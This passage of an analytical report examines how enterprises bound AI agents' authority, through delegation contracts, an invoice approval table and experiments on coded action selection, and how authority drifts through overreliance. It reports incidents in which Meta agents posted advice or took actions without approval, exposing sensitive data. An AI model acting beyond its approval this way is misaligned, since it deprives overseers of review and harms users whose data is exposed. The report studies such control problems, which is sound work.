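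Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, turn catalogue entries into code called typed action contracts. Each contract specifies the input format, the permission the user needs, the validation rules, and the function in the business application that performs the action. They tested their system in one deployed client-management application, where it completed 23 of 25 tasks without an unsafe execution. With permission filtering, validation and confirmation switched off, it completed 17. The test was small, covered the whole system, and was run by the people who built it, so it gives little information about the value of the written contracts alone.

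In the test, the system changed the wrong record twice when the protections were off. The user had permission for the action and the request was in the correct format, so neither check in the client application could catch the mistake. The contract for updating a client therefore specifies that if several clients match a name, the system returns the candidates and waits for the user to choose.

A delegation contract sets out an agent's authority across one workflow. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) uses the term for an internal record, not a legal agreement. The template covers the authorised and prohibited actions, the evidence an agent needs before it acts, the escalation triggers, who can suspend the agent, and the versions of the model, tools and data sources. The contract assigns one of three tiers: advisory, conditional automation or delegated execution. The workflow's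 manager owns the contract, and a senior business owner approves the tier before the agent can change records or contact anyone outside the company.

Holmström wants companies to fill in the contract only when a chatbot's output can become an organisational action without substantial human rework. This includes routing customers' cases but usually excludes brainstorming. Holmström illustrates the contract with a billing department but reports no trial of it.

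Buiting (2026), in *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, adds a history of the reasons. The Delegation Decision Artefact, developed in a master's project at the University of Groningen, is a versioned record with five parts:

1. the basis for the decision, including the evidence and assumptions
2. the outer boundary within which the organisation considered delegating authority
3. the authority it actually delegated, with each action classed as permitted, escalation-required or prohibited
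4. the arrangements for monitoring and enforcement
5. the history of changes, with the trigger and evidence for each

Buiting's design requires the organisation to narrow the delegation if it cannot monitor an action adequately. A reader can also see why a limit exists, which helps when somebody later wants to raise that limit.

Buiting applied the underlying idea to a proposed system of four documentation agents at CGI, an IT services company, which exposed missing boundaries and review triggers. Six CGI consultants answered a questionnaire and three took part in a discussion. They rated the expected relevance of agents within two years at 3.8 out of 5, but the readiness of current processes to govern them at 2.7. These results suggest that the consultants recognised the problem, but do not show that the artefact solves it, because Buiting did not put the full design into operation.

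The Responsibility-Oriented Agents design, described in Stack Overflow's *From capabilities to responsibilities*, limits an agent's output more strictly. The agent may use read-only tools, but to change anything it must emit a structured "PolicyProposal". Other software checks the proposal against a contract that the agent can neither read nor modify. In one example, an AI insurance agent may propose cover for properties worth up to £10 million. Its proposal for a £15 million property goes to a senior underwriter, who no longer has to review every £2 million case.

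The design separates this contract from the agent's mission, which describes what the agent should try to achieve. In Sun's notation, the contract determines the feasible set ℱ(*c*) and the mission guides the ranking *U*. Like Viswambaran's filter, the software relies on the facts it receives, so a rule against insuring fireworks businesses will not stop a proposal that labels a fireworks warehouse "Commercial Property". A specification should therefore also name the source of each field that a check depends on.

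| Form | What the authority attaches to | What it adds | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action catalogue | A type of action | A risk-based level for each action | Unnamed incidents; no reported test |
| Typed action contract | A function in an application | Permissions and validation in code | 25 tasks in one application, as part of a whole system |
| Delegation contract | An agent in one workflow | An owner, a tier, and rules for suspension and review | A worked example; no reported test |
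| Delegation Decision Artefact | A deployment over time | Reasons and a history of changes | One proposed deployment, six questionnaires and a discussion among three people |
| Responsibility-Oriented Agent | A role with a machine-readable contract | Proposals as the only route to a change | Code samples; no reported test |

This evidence can't show which form prevents the most mistakes. The forms overlap, so a company can combine them. The invoice specification below takes its rows from an action catalogue, and its owners and review dates from a delegation contract.

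### The invoice workflow written out

This table names who performs each part of a decision. The finance director approves the standing rules.

| Decision point | Permitted actions | Proposes | Selects | Authorises | Executes | Reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise a mismatch | Assign a listed category or "unclear" | Language model | Acceptance rule | Standing rule | Case software | Accounts clerk |
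| Pay up to 10,000 euros | Release, hold, escalate | Fixed list | Trained policy | Standing rule | Payment gateway | Accountant, by recovering the money |
| Pay more than 10,000 euros | Release, hold, escalate | Fixed list | Trained policy | Accountant | Payment gateway | Accountant, by recovering the money |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Change, refuse | Supplier, in writing | Records clerk | Second records clerk | Supplier database | Head of supplier records |
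| Declare a discrepancy resolved | Resolve, keep open | Language model or accounts clerk | Accounts clerk | Buyer who placed the order | Case software | Accountant, by reopening the case |
| Recover a wrong payment | Claim a refund, deduct it from the next invoice, write it off | Accounts clerk | Accountant | Finance director for write-offs; otherwise a standing rule | Accounts clerk | Finance director |
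| Change a limit, a weight, the model or the policy | Adopt, refuse | Any owner | Head of accounts | Finance director | IT staff | IT staff, by restoring the previous version |

The remaining entries give the limits and the people responsible.

| Decision point | Limits | Escalation route | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise a mismatch | "Agreed freight surcharge" needs a quote from the purchase order | Accounts clerk; the category stays "unclear" | H. Brandt, head of accounts | 15 January 2027 |
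| Pay up to 10,000 euros | All invoices on one order count together; no payment to an unconfirmed account | Accountant; the payment stays on hold | H. Brandt | 15 January 2027 |
| Pay more than 10,000 euros | The accountant must read the purchase order as well as the model's explanation | Finance director; the payment stays on hold | H. Brandt | 15 April 2027 |
| Change a supplier's bank account | A clerk must phone a number already on file | Head of supplier records; payments to the supplier wait | S. Levy, head of supplier records | 15 April 2027 |
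| Declare a discrepancy resolved | Written evidence; above 500 euros, the head of purchasing replaces the buyer as authoriser | Head of purchasing; the case stays open | P. Novak, head of purchasing | 15 January 2027 |
| Recover a wrong payment | Every write-off needs a recorded cause | Finance director; the claim stays open | H. Brandt | 15 April 2027 |
| Change a limit, a weight, the model or the policy | Tests on past invoices must come first | Chief executive; the current version stays in use | R. Haas, finance director | 15 January 2027 |

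Counting all invoices on one order together stops a supplier from avoiding the accountant by splitting a 12,000-euro bill in two. A supplier with two separate orders could still stay below the threshold on each, so the review should look for that pattern. Every escalation route also includes a safe state for the case to stay in until somebody answers.

### Who may declare a discrepancy resolved

The fifth row would be easy to omit because marking a discrepancy as resolved looks like bookkeeping and doesn't immediately move money. In Subbarayalu's default catalogue, this step would probably count as an "update" and need no prior approval.

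Marking an exception as resolved removes the reason for holding the payment, so the trained policy may release it. The change of status also becomes part of the supplier's history, which the policy uses for later invoices. Marking a false surcharge as resolved can therefore make the policy more likely to pay the next one. Holmström includes closing and recording among the actions that can create a wrong commitment, and recommends a check before anyone closes an exception.

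Without a rule, the status could change by accident. The language model might write "The surcharge matches the freight terms, no open issues", and the case software might treat this as a resolution. Subbarayalu describes a similar failure in healthcare, where an agent summarised a case and sent a message that readers mistook for clinical approval.

The specification allows the model to propose a resolution but not to change the status. The accounts clerk checks the documents, and the buyer confirms that the company agreed to the charge. For the 600-euro surcharge, the head of purchasing must confirm this instead of the buyer. *MiniCorp* (2026), a design for a company of AI agents, similarly allows one role to be responsible for the data that reveals a problem while another has authority over the action that resolves it.

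### Work that nobody can list in advance

Invoices vary in only a few ways, but an agent that arranges travel or assists lawyers will receive requests nobody foresaw, so any list of its permitted actions would have gaps.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, respond by specifying the conditions that an action must meet. They call the set of actions that meet them a delegation envelope:

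*D* = {*a* ∈ 𝒜 : σ(*a*) ∧ ε(*a*) ∧ π(*a*) ∧ ι(*a*)}

An action *a* is inside the envelope *D* only if it fits the task (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and falls within the agent's institutional authority (ι). In the paper's example, an agent rebooks a trip after a meeting moves, under rules that don't require anyone to list the possible flights. It may hold a fare without approval if the journey is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the price rises by no more than a declared cap, such as 200 dollars. It needs approval to buy a ticket or alter an international journey.

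The specification also needs a default for actions that nobody anticipated. In one installation that *AZOWL AgentOps* examines, the agent starts in read-only mode with no permitted tools and no grants to act. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) says that limiting the resources an agent can reach is easier than constraining everything it might do. For example, the invoice company could let an agent that answers suppliers' emails reach order records but not the payment gateway.

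These replies only partly solve the problem. Armesto and Kolb point out that two steps can each be permissible while the combination is forbidden. For example, a person might be allowed to draft some payment instructions and approve others, but not to do both for the same payment. The specification therefore needs rules for sequences and totals as well as for single actions.

Some conditions also require judgement. For uncertain cases, Armesto and Kolb propose that an agent may act only if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. If a language model estimates that probability, its errors can give the agent more authority than intended. Their paper is a conceptual framework and does not test the envelope experimentally. For serious or irreversible actions, it seems safer to use conditions that ordinary code can check and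 send all other cases to people, although this will produce more escalations in open-ended work.

### Tables that go out of date

The invoice table will be wrong in places within months as staff leave, suppliers change their terms, and developers replace models. An outdated table can be worse than none if people trust it.

The permission itself should expire, because people can ignore a review date in a document. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, each delegation has an end time, and the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) makes the validity field of a delegation contract a run-time check, with a separate error code for a stale grant. However, if H. Brandt is on holiday on 15 January, expiry may stop small payments, so the company needs a deputy and enough staff to handle the invoices by hand.

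Holmström lists events that should trigger a new approval before the scheduled date, including an update to the model or prompt, a new data source, an incident, and a shift in how often staff override the agent. Buiting proposes that the organisation define in advance which changes are significant, so that staff don't have to argue about it after each one.

Keeping fewer copies of the same rule also helps. Sohail and Haider use one source to generate both the input format that the model receives and the format that the software enforces, so the two cannot diverge. By contrast, an operator has to publish each new version of their list of available actions. This makes it possible to inspect versions and return to an earlier one, but the list can lag behind the application until someone publishes an update.

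Specifying roles takes staff time. Stack Overflow's article acknowledges that contracts need authors, owners, reviews and version control, and describes the design as excessive for low-risk assistants. Buiting found that CGI had related roles and approval structures but had not assigned anyone to specify an agent's authority, monitor the agent in those terms or approve it before deployment. A company in that position should probably start with a few decisions that move money or are hard to reverse, because it is more likely to keep a short table up to date.

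## Does moving action selection out of the language model improve results?

A specification can authorise either the language model or a separate component to select actions. People who favour a separate component expect it to improve outcomes, make faults easier to find, and clarify authority. An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For example, even if a rule selects actions no better than the model does, it might still make it obvious why the company held a payment.

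### Asking or acting

Sun, who defined a decision point by its actions, its context and a repeatable decision function, ran three experiments comparing this design with a single prompt. In the simplest, a program has to book a meeting from a request that may omit up to four facts: the date, start time, duration and attendees. The program has six turns, and in each it can ask the user a question or create the calendar entry.

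In the prompt version, a language model reads the conversation and chooses between asking and booking in one call. The explicit version divides the work:

1. A language model marks each of the four facts as present or missing.
2. Ordinary code divides the number of facts present by four.
3. If the result is 1, the code selects booking. If it is lower, or if the last attempt at booking failed, the code selects asking.
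4. A language model writes the question or the calendar entry.

Sun ran both versions on Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct entry.

| Missing facts | Granite, one prompt | Granite, explicit rule | Llama 3, one prompt | Llama 3, explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
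| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 45% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

When all four facts were missing, the prompt version on Granite averaged three questions and 2.9 premature booking attempts per run, which used up its turns. Vague references also misled it. With two facts missing, it succeeded every time if the request simply omitted them, but only half the time if the request mentioned "Jack's usual time". An invoice that charges for "freight as agreed" could cause the same mistake, because it mentions an agreement without evidence of one.

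Sun ran each scenario only ten times, so the 10% in the table is a single success. All eight scenarios concern the same meeting. A system with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten runs about once in every eighteen sets, so the explicit version's perfect scores may overstate its reliability. The gap between the versions when four facts are missing is still far too large to be due to chance.

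The two versions also differ in more than what selects the action. The explicit version's instructions count a vague reference as a missing fact. Its code keeps a fact marked as present once the model has found it, asks about all the missing facts together, and never tries to book twice in a row. The other version's prompt only tells the model to ask about anything missing or unclear. A better prompt could include some of these rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having code select the action.

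### Writing the rule into the prompt

Sun's second experiment partly addresses this objection. The program has to find one person among 200 from an incomplete description. It can ask for another attribute (such as the person's location), inspect a candidate, or reject it and try another. Sun ran each scenario 20 times and added a version whose prompt contains advice on when to ask.

In a scenario with 13 matching candidates, the plain prompt succeeded in 85% of runs, the prompt with advice in 95%, and the explicit coded rule in 100%. In another, where the first candidate was wrong and many remained, the rates were 95%, 100% and 100%. Five percentage points represent a single run here, so written advice did about as well as code. The code used exact thresholds, while the advice was only that asking is "usually safer" when there are many candidates.

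The large difference came in a scenario that Sun calls a correlated update. The explicit rule succeeded in 100% of runs, blindly trying one candidate after another in 60%, and each of the two prompts in 35%. In this scenario, twelve people match the description at first, and asking for the location leaves five. The first candidate inspected is always wrong. The explicit rule then removes both that candidate and a second person with the same job level, leaving three.

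Sun attributes the prompts' failures to the language model not having this shorter list when it chose. The scenario therefore shows the value of keeping an up-to-date record of the case. A model given the same record might have chosen as well as the code did. The second removal is also a guess, since ruling out one person at a certain job level doesn't rule out others at that level. Sun created this scenario by adding ten people to the data, and here the guess happens to be right.

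### Stopping without an answer

The third experiment uses 150 real questions from a public collection. A search program returns three passages of text, and the system can stop there or fetch three more, up to twice. A run succeeds if the passages contain the answer when the system stops. The informative cases are 50 questions whose answer appears only after further searching. On these, one prompt succeeded 12% of the time. When the same model only estimated whether the passages contained the answer, and code compared the estimate with a threshold, success rose to 86%. (Sun's results table gives 14% and 88%.)

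In 28 of the prompt version's 44 failures, the model reported that the answer was missing and then selected "stop". This is the clearest evidence in the three experiments for separating assessment from selection, because the action contradicted a correct assessment. The equivalent in the invoice workflow would be a model that reports no evidence for a surcharge and releases the payment anyway.

The size of the gain depends on the scoring. A rule that always fetched all nine passages would have scored 100% on these 50 questions, because Sun selected questions whose answers were in those passages. The explicit version's extra caution led to more unnecessary searches on the easy questions, where the first three passages were enough. It made 0.62 unnecessary searches per question, compared with 0.10 for the prompt.

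### Where a model alone does as well

Handschuh and colleagues tested larger tasks and report no gain from the hybrid in several of them. In their main comparison, a system asks a person a series of questions and reaches a decision under a protocol. In the hybrid, rules determine each question and the final decision, while language models phrase the questions and judge the answers. In the alternative, a model receives all the rules and conducts the whole conversation.

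| Task | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols of up to 48 questions | At least 58 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 |
| Protocol of 64 questions | 39 of 60 | All correct |
| Protocol of 96 questions | 31 of 60 | All correct |
| Protocols, with the model's reasoning switched off | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Reading documents with an 8-billion-parameter model | 60% | 45% |
| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
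| Telephone triage, after a correction to the hybrid | 274 of 280 | 278 of 280 |

A reasoning model could apply a few dozen rules by itself about as accurately as the rule engine. It began to fail often at 64 questions, and 45 of its 50 errors on the two longest protocols were unsafe. The hybrid was not much cheaper at that length, because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed.

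The hybrid did worse at reading documents because its acceptance rule required a word-for-word quote for every fact. The small model often found the right value but could not quote the source exactly, so the rule rejected correct answers. The invoice company would face the same risk if it demanded a quote for every freight surcharge. The company should check how often its model can quote the purchase order correctly before adopting such a rule.

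Rules had a clear advantage in making complete lists. Given 100 agreements, a model alone could answer questions about single cases, but at a low reasoning setting it got none of six complete lists right. When the model extracted the facts once and rules compiled the lists, the hybrid answered all ten test questions correctly. The extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the extraction would pay for itself only after about 37 questions, even if the rules ran for free. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid.

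Model size also matters. Handschuh and colleagues tested six local models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter model was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, but none of the six met their standard when applying the rules alone. A company that must keep its data on its own machines may therefore gain more from a hybrid than one that can use the strongest hosted models.

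These comparisons are more varied than Sun's, and the researchers fixed their designs and criteria before the runs. However, they developed the rule engine they were testing, and most of the measurements use invented protocols and one family of models. They also cite a hackathon entry but did not rerun it. In its simulations, the violation rate was 16.4% when a model chose a path and 10.5% when a rule engine did.

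### Reasoning before the decision

The result with reasoning switched off suggests another explanation for Sun's gaps. Sun's prompts asked small models for an action in one short call, and some of their failures might disappear if the models worked through the case first. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such reasoning helps when a model selects the action itself, in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*.

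They used a Korean enterprise assistant with 27 billion parameters. For each request it must choose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, call one tool, call several, escalate to a person, or refuse. They compared three ways of reading out its choice:

- The model writes a structured object (in the JSON format) that names the action.
- The software compares the model's scores for seven tokens, one for each action, and takes the highest.
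- A small additional network, trained for the purpose, reads the model's internal state and scores the seven actions.

On 2,800 requests under policies like those in its training, the assistant chose correctly 93.5% of the time when it reasoned and wrote an object, and 94.1% when it output a single token without reasoning first. The single-token method was also faster, with a median of 0.085 seconds against 8.9, and more repeatable. When the researchers restarted the model and reran the same requests, 0.29% of the single-token choices changed, compared with 3% of the choices made with reasoning.

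Han and colleagues built a test of 300 requests involving unfamiliar policies. A hidden program stores the facts of each case, such as whether a customer has confirmed a change, and uses fixed rules to derive the correct action. Other language models then write the policy and the request without access to the correct action. In one pair of cases, a customer asks how an insurance claim is progressing, and the assistant should answer if the notes already give the current status or look it up if they don't.

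| Accuracy on unfamiliar policies | Structured object | Single token |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| With reasoning | 85.3% | 88.0% |

The assistant needed to reason when the policy was new. Reasoning also helped on a second version of the test, in which other models had rewritten the same cases. The output format made no detectable difference without reasoning, and the gap with reasoning is hard to interpret because the two formats came with different instructions. The trained network reached 74.6% without reasoning.

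The comparison in Han and colleagues' first run was misleading because the structured object, which scored 85.3%, had reasoning switched on and the single token, which scored 70.7%, did not. Sun's comparisons may have a similar problem, because the explicit version makes a separate call to assess the case before selecting an action.

Reasoning only when the model is unsure could save money. Han and colleagues tried this with a confidence threshold and reached 85.7% with the model reasoning on half of the cases. The saving was limited because the model was often confident but wrong about unfamiliar policies. Extra training on particular distinctions, such as when to answer and when to call a tool, improved how the model handled them but had no detectable effect on a distinction left out of the training. For the invoice company, reasoning for nine seconds on each of 300 invoices would take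 45 minutes of computing a week, so the company would have little reason to skip it.

The study doesn't test an outside selector, because the model chooses the action in all three arrangements. It also covers only one model and uses invented policies. Still, the test's design suggests how an outside selector could help. The hidden program always finds the correct action when given the right facts, so a hybrid in which the model extracts the facts and code applies the rules would fail only when the extraction was wrong. Han and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen.

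### A minimum the model cannot lower

A company can also leave action selection with the model and restrict only the dangerous errors. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) does this for a process that sets up accounts and access for new employees. Company policy requires a person to approve cases in which the new employee will have access to sensitive systems.

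The possible actions form a scale from least to most cautious. The model proposes one, a rule calculates the minimum that policy requires, and the system carries out the more cautious of the two, as in Handschuh and colleagues' payment desk:

executed action = max(model's proposal, policy minimum)

If the model proposes enhanced checks for an employee whose role requires human approval, the system asks for human approval. If policy requires only the lowest level, the system follows the model's proposal. The system also checks the format of its input, accepts only actions from a fixed list, and has a fixed fallback rule.

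Pacella and colleagues tested 166 employee profiles, of which 43 required human approval. Without the minimum, the language model Qwen2.5 escalated none of the 43 to a person, although its own assessments had identified a raised risk. As in Sun's search experiment, the model's action did not follow from its assessment. Another model, llama3.1, escalated all 43 but also some profiles that did not need approval. With the minimum, the systems using either model escalated all 43, and the one using Qwen2.5 escalated no others.

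Overall accuracy would have hidden Qwen2.5's failure. A system that never asked for human approval would still be right about the 123 profiles that did not need it, or 74% of the total. A company comparing designs should therefore keep a separate count of the errors it most wants to avoid.

The perfect result with the minimum follows almost directly from the formula, because a rule that can identify the 43 cases from their recorded fields will escalate them whatever the model proposes. The rule cannot prevent llama3.1's unnecessary escalations, because taking the maximum never makes an action less cautious. Pacella and colleagues also limit their guarantee to correct inputs and a correct policy.

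### Finding the faulty component

In Sun's Llama 3 experiment, the explicit version made a fault easier to find. It unexpectedly did worse with one missing fact than with two. The records showed that the model had correctly marked only the duration as missing and the code had correctly chosen to ask, but the model that wrote the question asked about the date and time instead. Sun told it to ask only about the listed facts and changed nothing else. Success with one missing fact rose from 75% to 100%.

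Handschuh and colleagues improved their triage system in the same way. They found in the recorded verdicts that its 37 errors had a single cause, which they corrected in the component that judges callers' answers. The corrected system was right in 199 of 200 runs with new callers.

Rules kept outside a prompt can also be checked for faults before the system handles any case. Handschuh and colleagues planted faults in sets of rules, such as a rule that could never apply. Ordinary checking programs found every structural fault. Language models that reviewed equivalent code and prompts found the rule that could never apply in only two or three of ten samples once there were 64 rules.

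Diagnosing a single prompt is still possible. Sun sorted the 44 failures in the search experiment into three kinds by reading the model's written reasons. But a written reason may not have determined the action, and in 28 of those failures the two plainly disagreed. In the explicit version, by contrast, the recorded estimate is the number the code used.

Separating action selection from the language model shows which component failed but may not explain why. In one remaining Llama 3 failure, the record shows that the model marked the attendees as present when the request was for a meeting with "the usual team", but not why it did so. Sun also did not test whether engineers find faults faster in the explicit version, so the evidence for this benefit is limited to worked examples.

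### Which benefits depend on weak models?

Better outcomes are the benefit most likely to shrink as models improve. Sun expects stronger models or more careful prompts to narrow some of the gaps, and the results already support this. Written advice closed most of the gap when the model could see the relevant facts, and a reasoning model matched the rule engine on protocols of up to 48 questions. The advantage on longer protocols may last for some time, but the 64-question limit applied only to particular models.

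Sun, Pacella and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all tested models that a company could run on its own computers. Their percentages are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026, which may well handle a calendar request without help. A fair test would give the same strong model the same facts and the same chance to reason, and vary only whether the model or code makes the final choice.

It is difficult to change the format of a model's decision without also changing its reasoning. Han and colleagues tried, but the model reasoned for a median of 280 tokens when they asked for a single action name and 964 when they left out the output instruction. Without that instruction, the single-token method also failed on almost every case. They abandoned the comparison because they could not separate the effects of format and reasoning.

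Making faults easier to find should remain useful as long as systems make mistakes. It may matter more when mistakes are rare, because engineers have fewer failures to infer the cause from. A company with a very reliable model might still decide that the extra components cost more to maintain than they save.

Clearer authority depends least on the model's accuracy because it comes from how the system is built. None of these experiments measures it. If a strong model misses one mandatory approval in a thousand, a company with 2,000 such cases a year should expect about two unapproved cases. A minimum approval requirement enforced in code would prevent both if the inputs are correct. It also records that the company, not the model, decided which cases need approval.

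## How does a component come to hold more authority than it was given?

Under the invoice company's specification, the language model categorises a mismatch and the trained policy selects an action. A year later, with the same table still in force, the model might in effect determine which invoices the company pays. This is role drift, a growing gap between the role the company assigned to a component and the role the component plays.

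A component's authority can drift in two ways. People or programs may begin to treat the model's interpretation as the decision, even though its permissions stay the same. Or the component's permissions may widen, along with people's readiness to approve whatever it proposes. Both can happen even if the original specification was sound.

### Advice that somebody follows

An accountant who reads the model's explanation that "the extra 600 euros is an agreed freight surcharge" can check it against the purchase order. After finding such explanations correct forty times in a row, the accountant might stop checking. Approval then depends on the model's explanation, although the accountant still clicks "approve" and the payment record names the accountant.

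The model needs no new credential for this, because the accountant has the right to pay. A list of the model's permissions therefore won't show the change. The damage a wrong sentence could cause also depends on what its readers can do, which may be far more than the model could do by itself.

Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or handing it a task it shouldn't have. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, separate from trust. An accountant who distrusts the model but approves its reading because sixty invoices are waiting still relies on it too much. They also describe overreliance as typically unintentional. The invoice company would have no written record of authority passing to the model, because nobody there would have chosen to transfer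 it.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database for overreliance, and counted an entry only if all three models agreed. They found that overreliance made up a sustained share of the reports from 2015 to 2025. The database holds only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how often people follow bad advice in ordinary use.

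### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum. The engineer had not approved the post, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. According to The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, only the person who requested the analysis should have seen the answer.

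The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. For nearly two hours, engineers could reach systems containing sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta classified the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. In a statement reproduced by Futurism, its spokesperson disputed the agent's part in the incident: "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, since a footer identified it as automated and the employee acknowledged this in the thread. The spokesperson also said the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the breach by knowing better or making other checks.

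The Information, by contrast, describes a rogue agent that acted without approval. The OECD's incident monitor does too, in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an entry whose text is AI-generated.

The agent published an answer without approval, and a person then made the change that exposed the data. Meta is right that the agent did not make that change. But publishing the answer was also an action, and it mattered because it let people act on the advice before the engineer had reviewed it. The engineer might have noticed the mistake, and the employee who followed the advice did not make up for the missing review.

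The agent therefore had a decision-enabling role on paper in the change that exposed the data, since it supplied information and a person chose. In practice, its answer seems to have determined the choice. The footer made no difference to the result. It identified the source of the advice, but readers still had to check whether the advice was correct.

Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that Meta's internal report listed further issues behind the breach, but doesn't say what they were. The public accounts also don't explain why one employee's change could expose so much data. They document the order of events fairly well, but readers can only infer how much of the harm came from the advice.

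In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reported that Meta employees had raised similar concerns about a newer agent, Muse, because it had taken actions no one asked for. They feared that it could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

### An outdated wiki page at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early 2026. Amazon says that only one of them involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

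An old wiki page came to guide changes to Amazon's retail systems, though nobody had decided that it should, because a tool drew on it and an engineer trusted the tool. Someone who opened the page directly might have noticed its age, which is easy to miss in a new answer based on it. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let the mistake have a broader impact than they should have, which is a separate fault from the bad advice.

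*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives a less tidy account, based on reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. Amazon had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for about six hours. An internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. A senior vice president wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It has not said which outage followed from the wiki advice, so there is no basis for attributing the six-hour outage to that advice.

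### How explanations affect what people accept

Too much else was happening in these incidents to isolate the effect of a fluent explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) isolated it in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the response was correct, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

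| What participants saw | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, probably because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants would have guessed anyway.

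Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. It also made people less curious. Among those who saw a wrong answer, 27.6% wanted to ask a follow-up question when they were given an explanation, compared with 65.3% when they weren't. This may be the more worrying result for an accounts department, because people often find mistakes by asking follow-up questions.

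Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, although people opened a link in only about 28% of cases. When a wrong answer came with both sources and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. An accountant who gets a persuasive paragraph and a link to the purchase order may therefore check less carefully than one who gets only the category and the link.

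Theta explained its own answers, but in the invoice workflow the language model may have to explain an action that a separate policy selected. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer to this arrangement. DeepSeek R1 answered difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and for two of the five groups of participants, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations. Each group had 25 high-school graduates who had studied these subjects, but not to the level of the problems. Each participant judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

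| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The pattern resembles Kim and colleagues' result, and the two-sided explanation looks promising. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap between two groups has to be about 14 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps for wrong answers are smaller.

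The paper's summary also overstates its results. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and conclude that one-sided explanations increase it. But in their results, false trust was lower with a one-sided explanation (43.9%) than with no explanation (47.3%). One-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but most of the additional answers they accepted were right.

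Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave a positive rating to 83% of the one-sided explanations, which the second model had written independently, and to 56.5% of the first model's own reasoning texts. People can evidently find an account of a decision helpful even when its source took no part in the decision. An accountant could likewise read "released because the surcharge matches the freight terms" and take this for the policy's reason, when the policy had responded mainly to the supplier's history.

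Neither experiment tested explanations of actions that a separate policy or optimiser had selected. Participants judged answers to questions, with no colleagues waiting and no company money at stake. The experiments measured only one step, the acceptance of a wrong output. Applying their results to an accountant who approves payments is an inference, and the size of the effect there could be quite different.

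### When the reader is a program

Software doesn't trust anybody, but it can still turn an interpretation into a decision. Let *x* stand for everything in an invoice and its supporting documents, and *f*(*x*) for the language model's summary. If the policy receives only the summary, it selects an action as follows:

*a* = π(*f*(*x*))

When a fixed policy maps each invoice summary to one action, the model that writes the summaries determines which differences between documents the policy can respond to. Suppose one invoice's purchase order allows freight surcharges and another's allows them "only by prior written agreement". If the model summarises both as "agreed freight surcharge", the policy will treat the two invoices the same way, however it is adjusted.

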